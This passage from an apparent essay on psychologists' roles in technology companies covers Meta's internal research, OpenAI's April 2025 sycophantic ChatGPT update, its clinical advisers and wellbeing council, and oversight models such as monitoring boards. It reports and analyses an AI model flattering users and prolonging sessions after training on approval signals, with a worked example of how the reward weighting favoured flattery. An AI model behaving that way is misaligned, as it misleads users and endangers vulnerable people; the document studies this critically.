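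| Meta presentation on teenagers' well-being, 2019 | The statement that "addiction is common on IG" | Attorneys general |
| Meta data scientist's comment | A warning that "driving sessions" encouraged the company to make its product more addictive | Attorneys general |

The data scientist's comment is probably the most telling item for behavioral scientists. According to the plaintiffs' brief, the data scientist had a doctorate in neuroscience and had taught a university course on addiction. In the comment, the data scientist also explained that intermittent rewards make behavior especially hard to stop. A company would hire such an expert to give this kind of advice, but the plaintiffs used it as evidence against Meta.

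Some of the other material is weaker than it sounds. Staff jokes about drugs in a chat are not measurements. Lanier also cited an exhibit showing that eighth graders who used social media for ten or more hours a week were 56 percent more likely to be unhappy. Jean Twenge, who signed the 2018 letter to the APA, had published the same figure in 2017, so Meta's staff had probably read it rather than discovered it themselves.

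Lanier also took the report on parental supervision to show that Instagram's design defeats parents' efforts to supervise. The report's researchers had found that teenagers with more signs of problematic use had parents who supervised them more. Worried parents tend to watch their children more closely, so this pattern does not show that supervision fails.

In the case brought by the attorneys general, Meta argued that it could not have lied by denying that its apps were addictive, because social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis. The judge was not persuaded, since Meta's public denials had not referred to a diagnosis. A jury could find the denials false if the apps were designed to make teenagers use them compulsively and to their detriment. Meta's argument has the same weakness as the claim that companion apps are harmless because nobody has proved them addictive.

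### When the duties conflict

Savage and Sattizahn do not mention a licence or APA membership in their statements, so the APA code may not have bound them. It is still a useful guide to the duties of a trained researcher in their position, partly because it has separate standards for honesty, misuse and confidentiality.

Standard 8.10 of the APA Ethics Code forbids psychologists to fabricate data and requires them to correct significant errors they discover in their published data. Standard 5.01 covers only public statements. Neither clearly covers an internal report from which a lawyer has removed a true finding. The code's principle of integrity does, but it is not enforceable.

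Standard 1.01, on misuse or misrepresentation of a psychologist's work, is more useful. If a company told the Senate that it could not study a question its psychologist had already studied, she would have to try to get the answer corrected. Writing to the executives who had approved it would probably satisfy the standard, which does not require her to write to the Senate.

The confidentiality rules protect both research participants and the company. A boy who describes a sexual approach needs the researcher to keep his identity secret, but his privacy does not give the company a reason to hide that such approaches happen. The company's own interest in confidentiality rests mainly on the employment contract and the code's respect for organizational clients. Standard 4.05 allows but does not require psychologists to disclose confidential information without consent to protect others from harm,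 where the law permits it. Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures.

The duty to protect the public is the weakest of the four. As with chatbots, standard 3.04 protects the teenagers a researcher interviews but probably not everyone else who uses the product. Standard 2.01(e) would arguably apply to virtual reality as an emerging area, but a researcher who asked to study the danger and was turned down could say that she had taken the reasonable steps the standard requires.

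| What the researcher does | Honest reporting | Correcting misuse | Confidentiality to the employer | Protecting the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the changes and stays | Fails | Fails | Satisfies | Fails, unless staying wins other safety changes |
| Refuses to sign the altered report | Satisfies for her own part | Partly | Satisfies | Does little if someone else signs |
| Objects in writing to executives | Satisfies | Satisfies inside the company | Satisfies | Depends on the executives |
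| Resigns quietly | Avoids further dishonesty | Leaves the old work uncorrected | Satisfies | Does little |
| Tells Congress or a regulator | Satisfies | Satisfies | Breaks it, sometimes lawfully | Helps if officials act |
| Gives documents to the press | Satisfies if the context is complete | Partly, since reporters may misread them | Breaks it, often with less legal protection | Helps if public pressure works |

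Raising objections with executives satisfies the most duties with the fewest drawbacks, and several people at Meta tried it. In 2020 a vice president of product design wrote to Zuckerberg to oppose lifting a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. She mentioned that one of her daughters had been hospitalized twice, partly because of body dysmorphia. Meta lifted the ban anyway.

In October 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Meta as a consultant, sent Zuckerberg survey results showing that about half of Instagram's users had a bad or harmful experience in the previous week. Béjar later testified that he got no reply. A researcher whose warning goes unanswered has done what the code clearly requires, but the users are no safer.

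Resigning protects a researcher's integrity more than it protects anyone else. Savage left in 2023 but did not testify until two years later, and parents learned nothing from her departure in the meantime. Meta also lost one of the few people there who wanted to ask about children's safety.

Disclosure informs the public, but it can also harm people other than the one who discloses. Savage told the senators she worried that her testimony would endanger her former colleagues and user research at Meta. She had seen the company restrict its researchers after Haugen's leak, supposedly to protect them from involvement in future leaks.

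These costs matter most when the harm is modest or an internal route is still open. If Sattizahn and Savage's accounts are accurate, the harm was serious and no internal route remained. They reported sexual approaches to children after Meta had, by their account, restricted the research that would have measured such approaches. Going to a Senate subcommittee was defensible because senators could demand answers and the participants stayed anonymous. The press was a riskier route for the Instagram slides, as the confusion over "one in three" showed, but Meta had already refused to give its research to senators who asked for it.

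### The incentive not to look

Meta's critics learned much of what they know from the work of people Meta had hired to look for harm, including a leaked slide on what teenagers told the company about suicidal thoughts. Insurance Journal noted that the allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat in the school districts' filing were mostly less detailed than those against Meta. That may be because Meta behaved worse, or because it did more research and left more of a record.

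The law strengthens this incentive because knowing about a danger can weaken a company's legal position. In the case brought by the attorneys general, Meta argued that its statements were not knowingly false, since the science was uncertain. An internal study is the best answer to that argument. Ignorance is not a complete defense, because a company can still be negligent about dangers it should have discovered. But a lawyer who wants to limit this year's risk has good reason to advise against a survey whose results may reach a jury.

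In 2023 Meta began a study of about 4,000 American teenagers, after what the plaintiffs' brief describes as a "legal escalation" to senior leaders. One employee objected to giving the project a catchy acronym because it would "sound more interesting when/if it leaks." Early results showed that 37 percent of the teenagers paid little attention to how they used Instagram. According to the plaintiffs, Meta never disclosed these results.

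Facebook, which had already drawn criticism by publishing its 2014 experiment on emotional contagion, told senators in 2021 that it kept internal research confidential to encourage "frank and open dialogue" among its staff. This argument has some merit. Researchers write blunt headlines so that busy product managers will act. If they expect hostile lawyers to quote their slides, they will write vaguer headlines, and the managers will learn less.

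The law could protect such research. US states already shield hospital committees' reviews of doctors' mistakes from use in many malpractice suits, so that doctors will speak openly. A similar rule for technology companies might encourage more research on harm, but it would also have kept some of the evidence from the jury in Los Angeles. Lanier told the senators that the companies had not volunteered any of her exhibits.

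A better model may be drug makers' duty to report serious side effects to the Food and Drug Administration. They cannot avoid this duty by not keeping records. A similar duty to measure and report specified harms would give companies less to gain from ignorance, since not having the data would break the rule.

AI companies face the same choice about chatbots. If a psychologist at a companion-app company proposed following up the next day with users the chatbot had tried to keep from leaving, the company's lawyer could point out that the answers might help a grieving family win a lawsuit. That would be sound legal advice, but if the company followed it, the psychologist would have no way to find out whether her work was hurting people.

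## ChatGPT's flattering update and OpenAI's clinical advisers

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published an account of the mistake, including its decision to overrule its testers' doubts. ChatGPT is a general assistant, not a companion app, but OpenAI was tracking how often people came back to it and had begun to use users' approval in training. Over the following months the company recruited psychiatrists, psychologists and other experts to advise it on users' well-being.

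### How users' approval entered the training

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI meant to give the model a more intuitive personality, but the update made it sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training process, in which the model learns first from sample replies and then from scores. The scores come from several reward signals that measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The weight engineers give each signal strongly affects the model's behavior.

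The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI had a sensible reason, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward replies that agree with them.

Adding users' approval as a training signal can make a model more flattering, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user asks about her plan to quit her job and sell candles. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favors the honest reply. If approval gets 40 percent of the weight and the main signal gets 60 percent, the honest reply totals 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Training then favors flattery, even though the main signal still scores replies the same way.

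OpenAI believes that something like this happened. The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The company concluded that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt when the user read it, so it can't show whether the advice still looked good a month later.

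### What the tests and the testers found

Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran it through fixed sets of test questions, safety checks, a small A/B test, and what staff called "vibe checks," in which experienced employees talked to the model. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly tested for harm by malicious users and were not meant to catch a model that harms a well-meaning user by agreeing with her. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch.

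The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model, but some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later described this as "the wrong call."

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then checked it by measuring approval, so a flattering model would do well in both training and testing. The fixed tests and safety checks did not depend on users' approval, but none of them tracked sycophancy, so the testers had the best chance of noticing it.

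Later reporting suggested that return visits played a larger part in the decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

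The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then the most useful warning never reached the formal record.

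The reporting does not establish that return visits alone decided the matter, because users also preferred HH's answers. OpenAI defends the measure by saying that people come back to a useful product. They often do, but they may also come back to a chatbot that tells them their ideas are brilliant. Return visits can't show which of these is happening, just as session length can't show whether a companion app is comforting someone or keeping her awake.

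A psychologist on the Model Behavior team would have had little evidence that HH hurt anyone. Under the APA's standard on scientific basis, she should not have claimed that it did, but she could reasonably have asked for a sycophancy test before the launch. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed one in 2022.

### A partial rollback

OpenAI began releasing the HH update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

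OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same problem.

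The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The HH update was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died on 11 April, two weeks before HH came out. ChatGPT may not have caused the crises, since people who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot. But the cases suggest that the risk to vulnerable users went beyond one bad update.

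In its account of the failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to explicitly approve each model's behavior before launch. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have stopped its launch, but OpenAI's own staff would still have decided whether the doubts were serious enough.

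### A psychiatrist, a network and a council

OpenAI brought in clinical expertise in three forms. In mid-2025 it announced hiring a full-time clinical psychiatrist with a background in forensic psychiatry, which deals with mental illness in legal settings. The psychiatrist would help research how its products affect users' mental health. In *OpenAI Says It's Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist*, Landymore doubted that the company would heed the psychiatrist's advice. The psychiatrist is probably Declan Grabb, who is a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team with a background in forensic psychiatry, according to the company's *AI in Clinical Mental Health*. He studies language models' effects on mental health, particularly among young and LGBTQ+ people.

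The Global Physician Network is much larger. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) put it at more than 250 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries, over 90 of whom had contributed to research on mental health. By late October the network had nearly 300 members, including psychologists, and more than 170 had worked on mental health. They wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, analyzed and rated the model's replies, and advised on the general approach. This hands-on work goes directly into training, and it resembles that of the psychologist who adds a line to a chatbot's tone guideline.

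OpenAI introduced its eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council would advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. Some members had already helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the alert that a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress.

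Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that the council had no suicide prevention expert. Raine's parents had sued OpenAI that August. The company's announcement did mention clinicians in the network who worked on crisis intervention, but they were not on the council, which would advise on OpenAI's broader approach to well-being.

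In its September announcement, OpenAI states that the council will advise on product, research and policy decisions but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make." Its October announcement repeats the point. Psychiatric Times (2025) had reported that OpenAI promised to give mental health professionals a much larger role in programming decisions. The clinicians got a larger role in preparing those decisions, but OpenAI still makes them.

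This is honest, and it lets advisers speak freely without answering for the whole product. But it also separates professional duties from the power to decide, because most of the advisers belong to professions with a code of ethics and the company that can overrule them does not.

### What the clinicians' work changed

In October 2025 OpenAI reported the results of this work in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which covers conversations where users show signs of psychosis or mania, talk of suicide or self-harm, or depend emotionally on ChatGPT. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each area, had outside experts review them, and trained the model to follow them. It compared the 3 October update of GPT-5 with earlier models in several ways.

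| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies in live use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630 replies) | 42% (507 replies) |
| Replies that passed an automated test of hard cases, August and October | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
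| Weekly users who showed possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. These estimates are uncertain because the conversations are so rare that even an accurate detector will flag many harmless ones, as OpenAI acknowledged. The declines measured in live use depend on the same kind of detection.

The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence in the table, since people with clinical experience read the replies. They are also less favorable to OpenAI than the automated tests, because a 39 percent fall leaves about three in five of the bad replies. The clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had flipped coins.

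The automated scores warrant more caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that other AI models did the grading and that the company built the new tests from cases its existing models handled badly. The tests are therefore demanding, and the low August scores do not describe ordinary conversations. A model later trained on the same guides should score higher.

All these figures also measure the model's replies, not their effects on the people who read them. That distinction matters in one of OpenAI's sample conversations, where a user tells ChatGPT that she would rather talk to AI than to real people. The sample reply tells her she deserves connection with others too, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. In another sample, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply suggests calling a professional or a friend but also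 includes the line "Let's keep talking."

A clinician could defend both replies, because open questions are a basic counseling technique and a frightened person should not feel abandoned. But they also prolong the session. OpenAI would have to look at what users did next to find out whether the replies lead them to call a friend or to stay up with ChatGPT.

Outside tests of GPT-5 had mixed results. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised its specific advice but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the model still handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. According to eWeek's *Experts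 Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist in Britain posed as patients with various conditions and received some dangerous advice.

OpenAI later worked on the weakness Vasan described. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced "safety summaries," short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network helped decide when ChatGPT should write a note and how long to use it. OpenAI said safe replies improved by 50 percent in simulated long conversations about suicide or self-harm. It scored the notes at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as a suicide risk because of something she never said.

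The clinicians' work did not change the company's commercial goals. Some users found the safer GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the month in which OpenAI published its mental health results, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the new version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A psychologist working on emotional reliance then would have been trying to reduce some people's attachment to a product that her employer wanted people to use more often. These aims can be compatible, since growth may come from new users, but somebody has to check that it does not come from lonely users.

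### The council and "adult mode"

OpenAI had dealt with erotic chatbots before. In 2020 Replika ran on its technology, and some users became distressed when the app began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing guidance on suicide and eating disorders. Some colleagues thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

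On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced its council, Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He also wrote that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI establishes eight-member wellness council to guide healthy AI interactions*. OpenAI said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being, but Altman had already promised the feature.

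Most of what is known about the council's answer comes from the Wall Street Journal. When OpenAI briefed the council on its planned erotic mode in January 2026, all eight members reportedly objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the members argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member mentioned people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." The company told the council that it would go ahead.

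Employees similarly worried that users would become compulsive, look for increasingly extreme material and neglect real relationships. The plan allowed erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video.

The objection about minors depended on how well OpenAI could tell teenagers from adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The Journal reported that the system at one point mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. Around 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, so if that rate held for all of them, the system would have misjudged about 12 million. Most of them might never have asked for erotica, but even a small share would be a large number of children. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied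 that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. That is a fair point about age checks in general, but a less persuasive reason to launch a product that relies on one.

In early March, OpenAI postponed the adult-content feature, saying it had more important work to do. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reported that the company told the Financial Times it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September the feature had no launch date and the existing restrictions still applied, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

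The council got the outcome it wanted, but how much it contributed is hard to know. OpenAI later wanted to study emotional attachment, a concern close to the council's main objection. But OpenAI had heard that objection in January and carried on until investors and technical problems added to the pressure.

The APA code's standard on organizational demands would probably apply to the psychologists on the council, since it covers organizations they are affiliated with as well as their employers. It more or less requires them to object openly in the meeting, as they did. If OpenAI had launched the feature and advertised it as the product of expert advice, the standard on misrepresentation would have required them to try to correct that claim. The code would not clearly have required them to tell the public about their objections, which users learned of only from the press, two months after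 the meeting.

### Advisers who became insiders

The council has also changed. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the eight original members:

- David Bickham
- Mathilde Cerioli
- Munmun De Choudhury
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary
- Sara Johansen
- David Mohr
- Andrew Przybylski
- Robert Ross

By June 2026 the announcement on OpenAI's website, still dated October 2025, listed only six advisers and thanked them as "this initial group." The revised text omitted Johansen and Przybylski and did not indicate that there had been eight.

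Johansen, a Stanford psychiatrist, had moved to a staff post at OpenAI by August 2026, when the company identified her as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. An earlier Stanford HAI profile, *Sara Johansen*, describes her as an adviser to start-ups, a consultant on mental health products, and director of clinical innovation at Brainstorm, the lab that Vasan directs and that later helped to test GPT-5. Nothing suggests that her connection to the lab affected the test. The field is small, though, and the people qualified to assess a chatbot's effects on mental health often know the people who work on it.

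The move could be good for users, because a head of policy can probably do more about a risky feature than an adviser who attends occasional meetings. But she is no longer independent, and the council she served on had unanimously objected to one of her future employer's plans. If members can expect job offers, some may soften their criticism without noticing. There is no evidence that Johansen did so.

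It is unclear why Przybylski is missing. He co-wrote the 2019 study that found only a weak link between adolescents' technology use and their well-being. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* still lists him as a member of the council and of a similar Google advisory body, so either that page or OpenAI's is out of date. He discloses both roles there, along with his research funding, and says he gives any profits to charity. Readers of his research can therefore take these roles into account, but most users can't do the same for the experts behind a chatbot.

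OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left at about the same time, in July 2026. A political theorist and former chief ethicist at Meta, she had joined in August 2025 and worked on ethical approaches to building models and on relations between people and AI. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that it did not plan to replace her directly. OpenAI responded that ethics does not belong to a single person or team and that several research teams consider it as they build models.

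This reply has some merit, because a lone ethicist is easy to ignore and a team that builds the model can act on a problem at once. But if ethics is part of everyone's job, it is harder to identify who should have objected. Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team and had overseen much of the work on vulnerable users, also left around that time.

### The APA's agreement to work with OpenAI

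On 6 August 2026 OpenAI and the American Psychological Association announced that they would work together on young people's mental health and AI. Earlier that year they had hosted a meeting of clinicians, researchers, teachers and young people. OpenAI's plans include guides for parents, materials to help clinicians and school psychologists recognize overreliance on AI, and further meetings with teenagers and families. The partners also expect to consider how to better suit AI to young people's stage of development.

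Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, justified the work by saying that the profession knows what responsible design looks like and must get that knowledge to "the people building these systems." The announcement did not disclose whether OpenAI is paying the APA for the work, or whether the APA needs OpenAI's consent to publish criticism. The two organizations already had a tie, since the APA publicly lists OpenAI among the founding supporters of its Center for Behavioral Science and AI.

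Two months later, Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, a version for younger users, and found that safeguards OpenAI had promised were not working (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The APA had only just begun its work with OpenAI and can't be blamed for the product. But a parent who had seen the August announcement might reasonably have assumed that psychologists had approved it.

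### Do such ties compromise the profession?

Critics can argue that OpenAI gets more from these relationships than the profession does. Experts' names can reassure a jury or a parent even when the company has rejected the experts' advice. OpenAI's announcements about mental health often mention how many experts it has consulted, and the company has a legal reason to want that record. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes consulting the council and the network on a new safety feature, then discusses lawsuits over users' mental health that a California court had combined.

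The APA's ties to OpenAI may also affect what the profession is willing to forbid. The APA is working with the company while writing the standards that will apply to psychologists there. It accommodated a powerful partner once before, when it let the Defense Department shape its guidelines on interrogation. Even if nobody is paid for an opinion, officials who value their access to a partner may put off questions that would endanger it.

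Defenders of clinicians' ties to OpenAI can answer that if clinicians refused to cooperate, people who know less would shape the same products. Hundreds of millions of people were already taking their problems to ChatGPT before OpenAI had systematic clinical advice. Outsiders can criticize the replies that users publish, but only people with access to the company can see how often a bad reply occurs and change the training that produces it. The clinicians' ratings suggest that this work prevented some harmful replies, which a psychologist who declined on principle would not have done.

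Both arguments are persuasive because they concern different problems. In October 2025 OpenAI knew too little about how to answer a person with delusions, wanted to learn, and improved when clinicians taught it. In the other episodes, somebody at the company already knew enough. Testers had noticed that HH was too eager to please. Krueger had warned about emotional reliance on chatbots years earlier, and said of some of the later harm that it "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The council told OpenAI what was wrong with adult mode. Expert advice works best when a company lacks knowledge, and is much less effective when the company would lose users by following it.

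So far, the APA's work with OpenAI mostly supplies knowledge. Guides for parents and school psychologists are useful, but they require little of OpenAI. The announced plans do not cover how OpenAI measures success, what a psychologist on its staff should refuse to do, or what happens if the APA recommends a change that would make teenagers use ChatGPT less. The APA could reduce the suspicion of bias by publishing the terms of the agreement, including any payment. It could also ask for something OpenAI might not want to give, such as data on whether the teenagers who return to ChatGPT most often are doing better or worse.

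## Forms of oversight inside companies, tested against the cases

OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update before launch, and its wellbeing council objected to erotic chats, but neither group could stop the company. Arrangements already used in technology companies, engineering and medicine would give such people more power.

### Five tests

The cases suggest five questions to ask about any form of oversight:

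- Does the overseer see the data? Cornell's board never reviewed Facebook's experiment on emotional posts because the company held the data.
- Is the overseer independent of the product's revenue? EVA AI's therapist would be paid by the company that loses money when a client deletes the app.
- Can the overseer stop a release? John Leso warned that harsh interrogation could do lasting harm, but had no power to end one.
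- Is the overseer protected from retaliation? Cayce Savage felt she would risk her job at Meta by asking what harms children were suffering.
- Does the process leave a public record? Users learned of the OpenAI council's objections only because someone told a newspaper.

The tests conflict because employees usually see the most data but depend most on the company, while outsiders can speak freely but see only what the company shows them.

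### Internal review of experiments

After criticism of its 2014 paper, Facebook set up an internal review process for research. Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, who worked there, described the process in 2016. In *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank that works with companies on data policy, presents theirs as the first public account. Facebook trained its researchers in privacy and research ethics. A researcher then took each proposal to a manager who knew the subject, and the manager could approve it or refer it to a group that included experts in law and policy. The group weighed the likely benefits against the risks, especially to vulnerable people such as teenagers, and asked whether users would expect such a study.

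Facebook's internal reviewers could see everything they needed, but they all worked for the company, and a study reached the group only if a manager sent it. Facebook did not publish the group's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often it refused.

The law professor Ryan Calo had proposed something similar before the scandal, in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013). He suggested that a government agency or the industry should commission a statement of ethical principles for research on consumers. Each large company would then form a small committee of employees with varied training, such as law and engineering, to review projects under rules fixed in advance. The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and look harder at others, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund.

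Calo expected review committees to benefit companies as well. A committee could spot a scandal before it happened, and the FTC might treat a good review process as a safe harbor that gives a company some protection from enforcement. After the Facebook controversy, he told a journalist that the company would have fared better with set criteria and "a record of when and why it was approved" (Stanford CIS, *Not all creepy*). He admitted that companies would find ways to game the system.

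The fast track is the easiest part to game, because the person who proposes a project also describes its purpose. A test of the "one more thing" farewell could be submitted as a study of "more satisfying endings." A committee could reduce this risk by sorting projects by what the team will measure. Any test whose main measure is session length or return visits would get a full review, whatever the proposal's title.

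### Advisory councils

Advisory councils cost little and can recruit people who would never join the company. Their usual weakness is that the company can ignore them, as OpenAI was free to do. In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, the Taser manufacturer, voted against a trial of Taser-armed drones for police. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members publicly resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations swayed the company after the vote had failed to, but a board can apply that pressure only once.

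Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over posts the company has removed or left up, has more formal power. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, it publishes its reasons, and it is funded by a $130 million trust that Meta set up and cannot take back. But the board reviews posts, not product experiments or ranking algorithms. In 2021 it complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a program that exempted prominent users from some of its rules. Its independence is worth copying, but a similar body for chatbots would need the right to see test results.

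### A licensed professional who must sign

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must sign and seal the plans for most public structures, which makes a named person responsible for them. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed a change to how the walkways hung that doubled the load on a critical connection, and the two engineers in charge had approved it without checking the calculation. Missouri revoked both engineers' licences.

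Most states exempt engineers from this rule when they design products for the manufacturer that employs them, so a car or a washing machine usually needs no seal. Defenders of this industrial exemption argue that manufacturers already answer for their products through safety rules and lawsuits, and that many engineers work on each design. Some gas utilities had a similar exemption until 2018, when a badly planned pipe replacement in Massachusetts caused explosions and fires that killed one person and damaged 131 buildings. Federal investigators called for an end to the exemption, and Massachusetts began requiring a professional engineer's approval for such work.

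Technology companies have some experience with personal sign-off. Under Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC, Mark Zuckerberg must regularly certify that the company complies with its privacy program, and he faces personal penalties for a false certification.

A sign-off rule for chatbots might require a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist to approve any change to how a companion app responds to a user's distress, loneliness or attempt to leave. In the Kansas City case, the dangerous change came after the original design, and a chatbot's replies likewise change during training and A/B tests. Approving fifty example farewells would therefore give little assurance. The clinician would need to approve the replies the finished model gives, based on a random sample of several hundred.

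### Boards that can stop a trial

Large drug trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians. During the trial, its members see which patients are getting the drug and how each group is doing, information the company's own staff normally don't have. The board can recommend stopping the trial. The company makes the formal decision but seldom refuses, because doctors would then be giving patients a drug that the independent experts consider unsafe.

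In December 2006, the board monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, a Pfizer cholesterol drug, counted 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among those not taking it. Pfizer stopped the trial of about 15,000 people almost immediately and abandoned the drug, on which it had reportedly spent about $800 million.

Boards rely on a stopping rule that they set before the trial starts. A companion-app company could do the same when testing the "one more thing" farewell. Suppose it asks a random sample of users the next day whether they stayed longer than they wanted. After 500 people from each group have answered, 12 percent of those who got the kind farewell and 17 percent of those who got the "one more thing" farewell say yes.

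The gap is five percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is about 2.2 points, so the gap is about 2.25 standard errors. Boards look at the data several times, and each look adds to the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, so a common rule is to stop early only if the gap reaches three standard errors. The test therefore continues. Once 2,000 people in each group have answered, the gap is still five points, but the standard error has fallen to about 1.1. The gap is now 4.5 standard errors, so the board stops the test.

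The comparison with medicine has limits. Regret about a long chat is harder to measure than deaths, because people's answers depend on how the survey words the question. And because a chatbot changes every few weeks, with no end point like a drug trial's, a board for chatbots would have to follow the product continuously, with fresh data on harm from each major version.

### Release rules

A release rule sets conditions that every new version must meet. Companies that run A/B tests already use "guardrail" measures, which must not get worse when a team tries to improve something else. The important choice is which measure to use as the guardrail. In 2020 the New York Times reported that Facebook had trained an algorithm to show people fewer posts of a kind that users considered "bad for the world." The algorithm succeeded, but people opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker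 version that did not reduce visits, which in effect made visits the guardrail.

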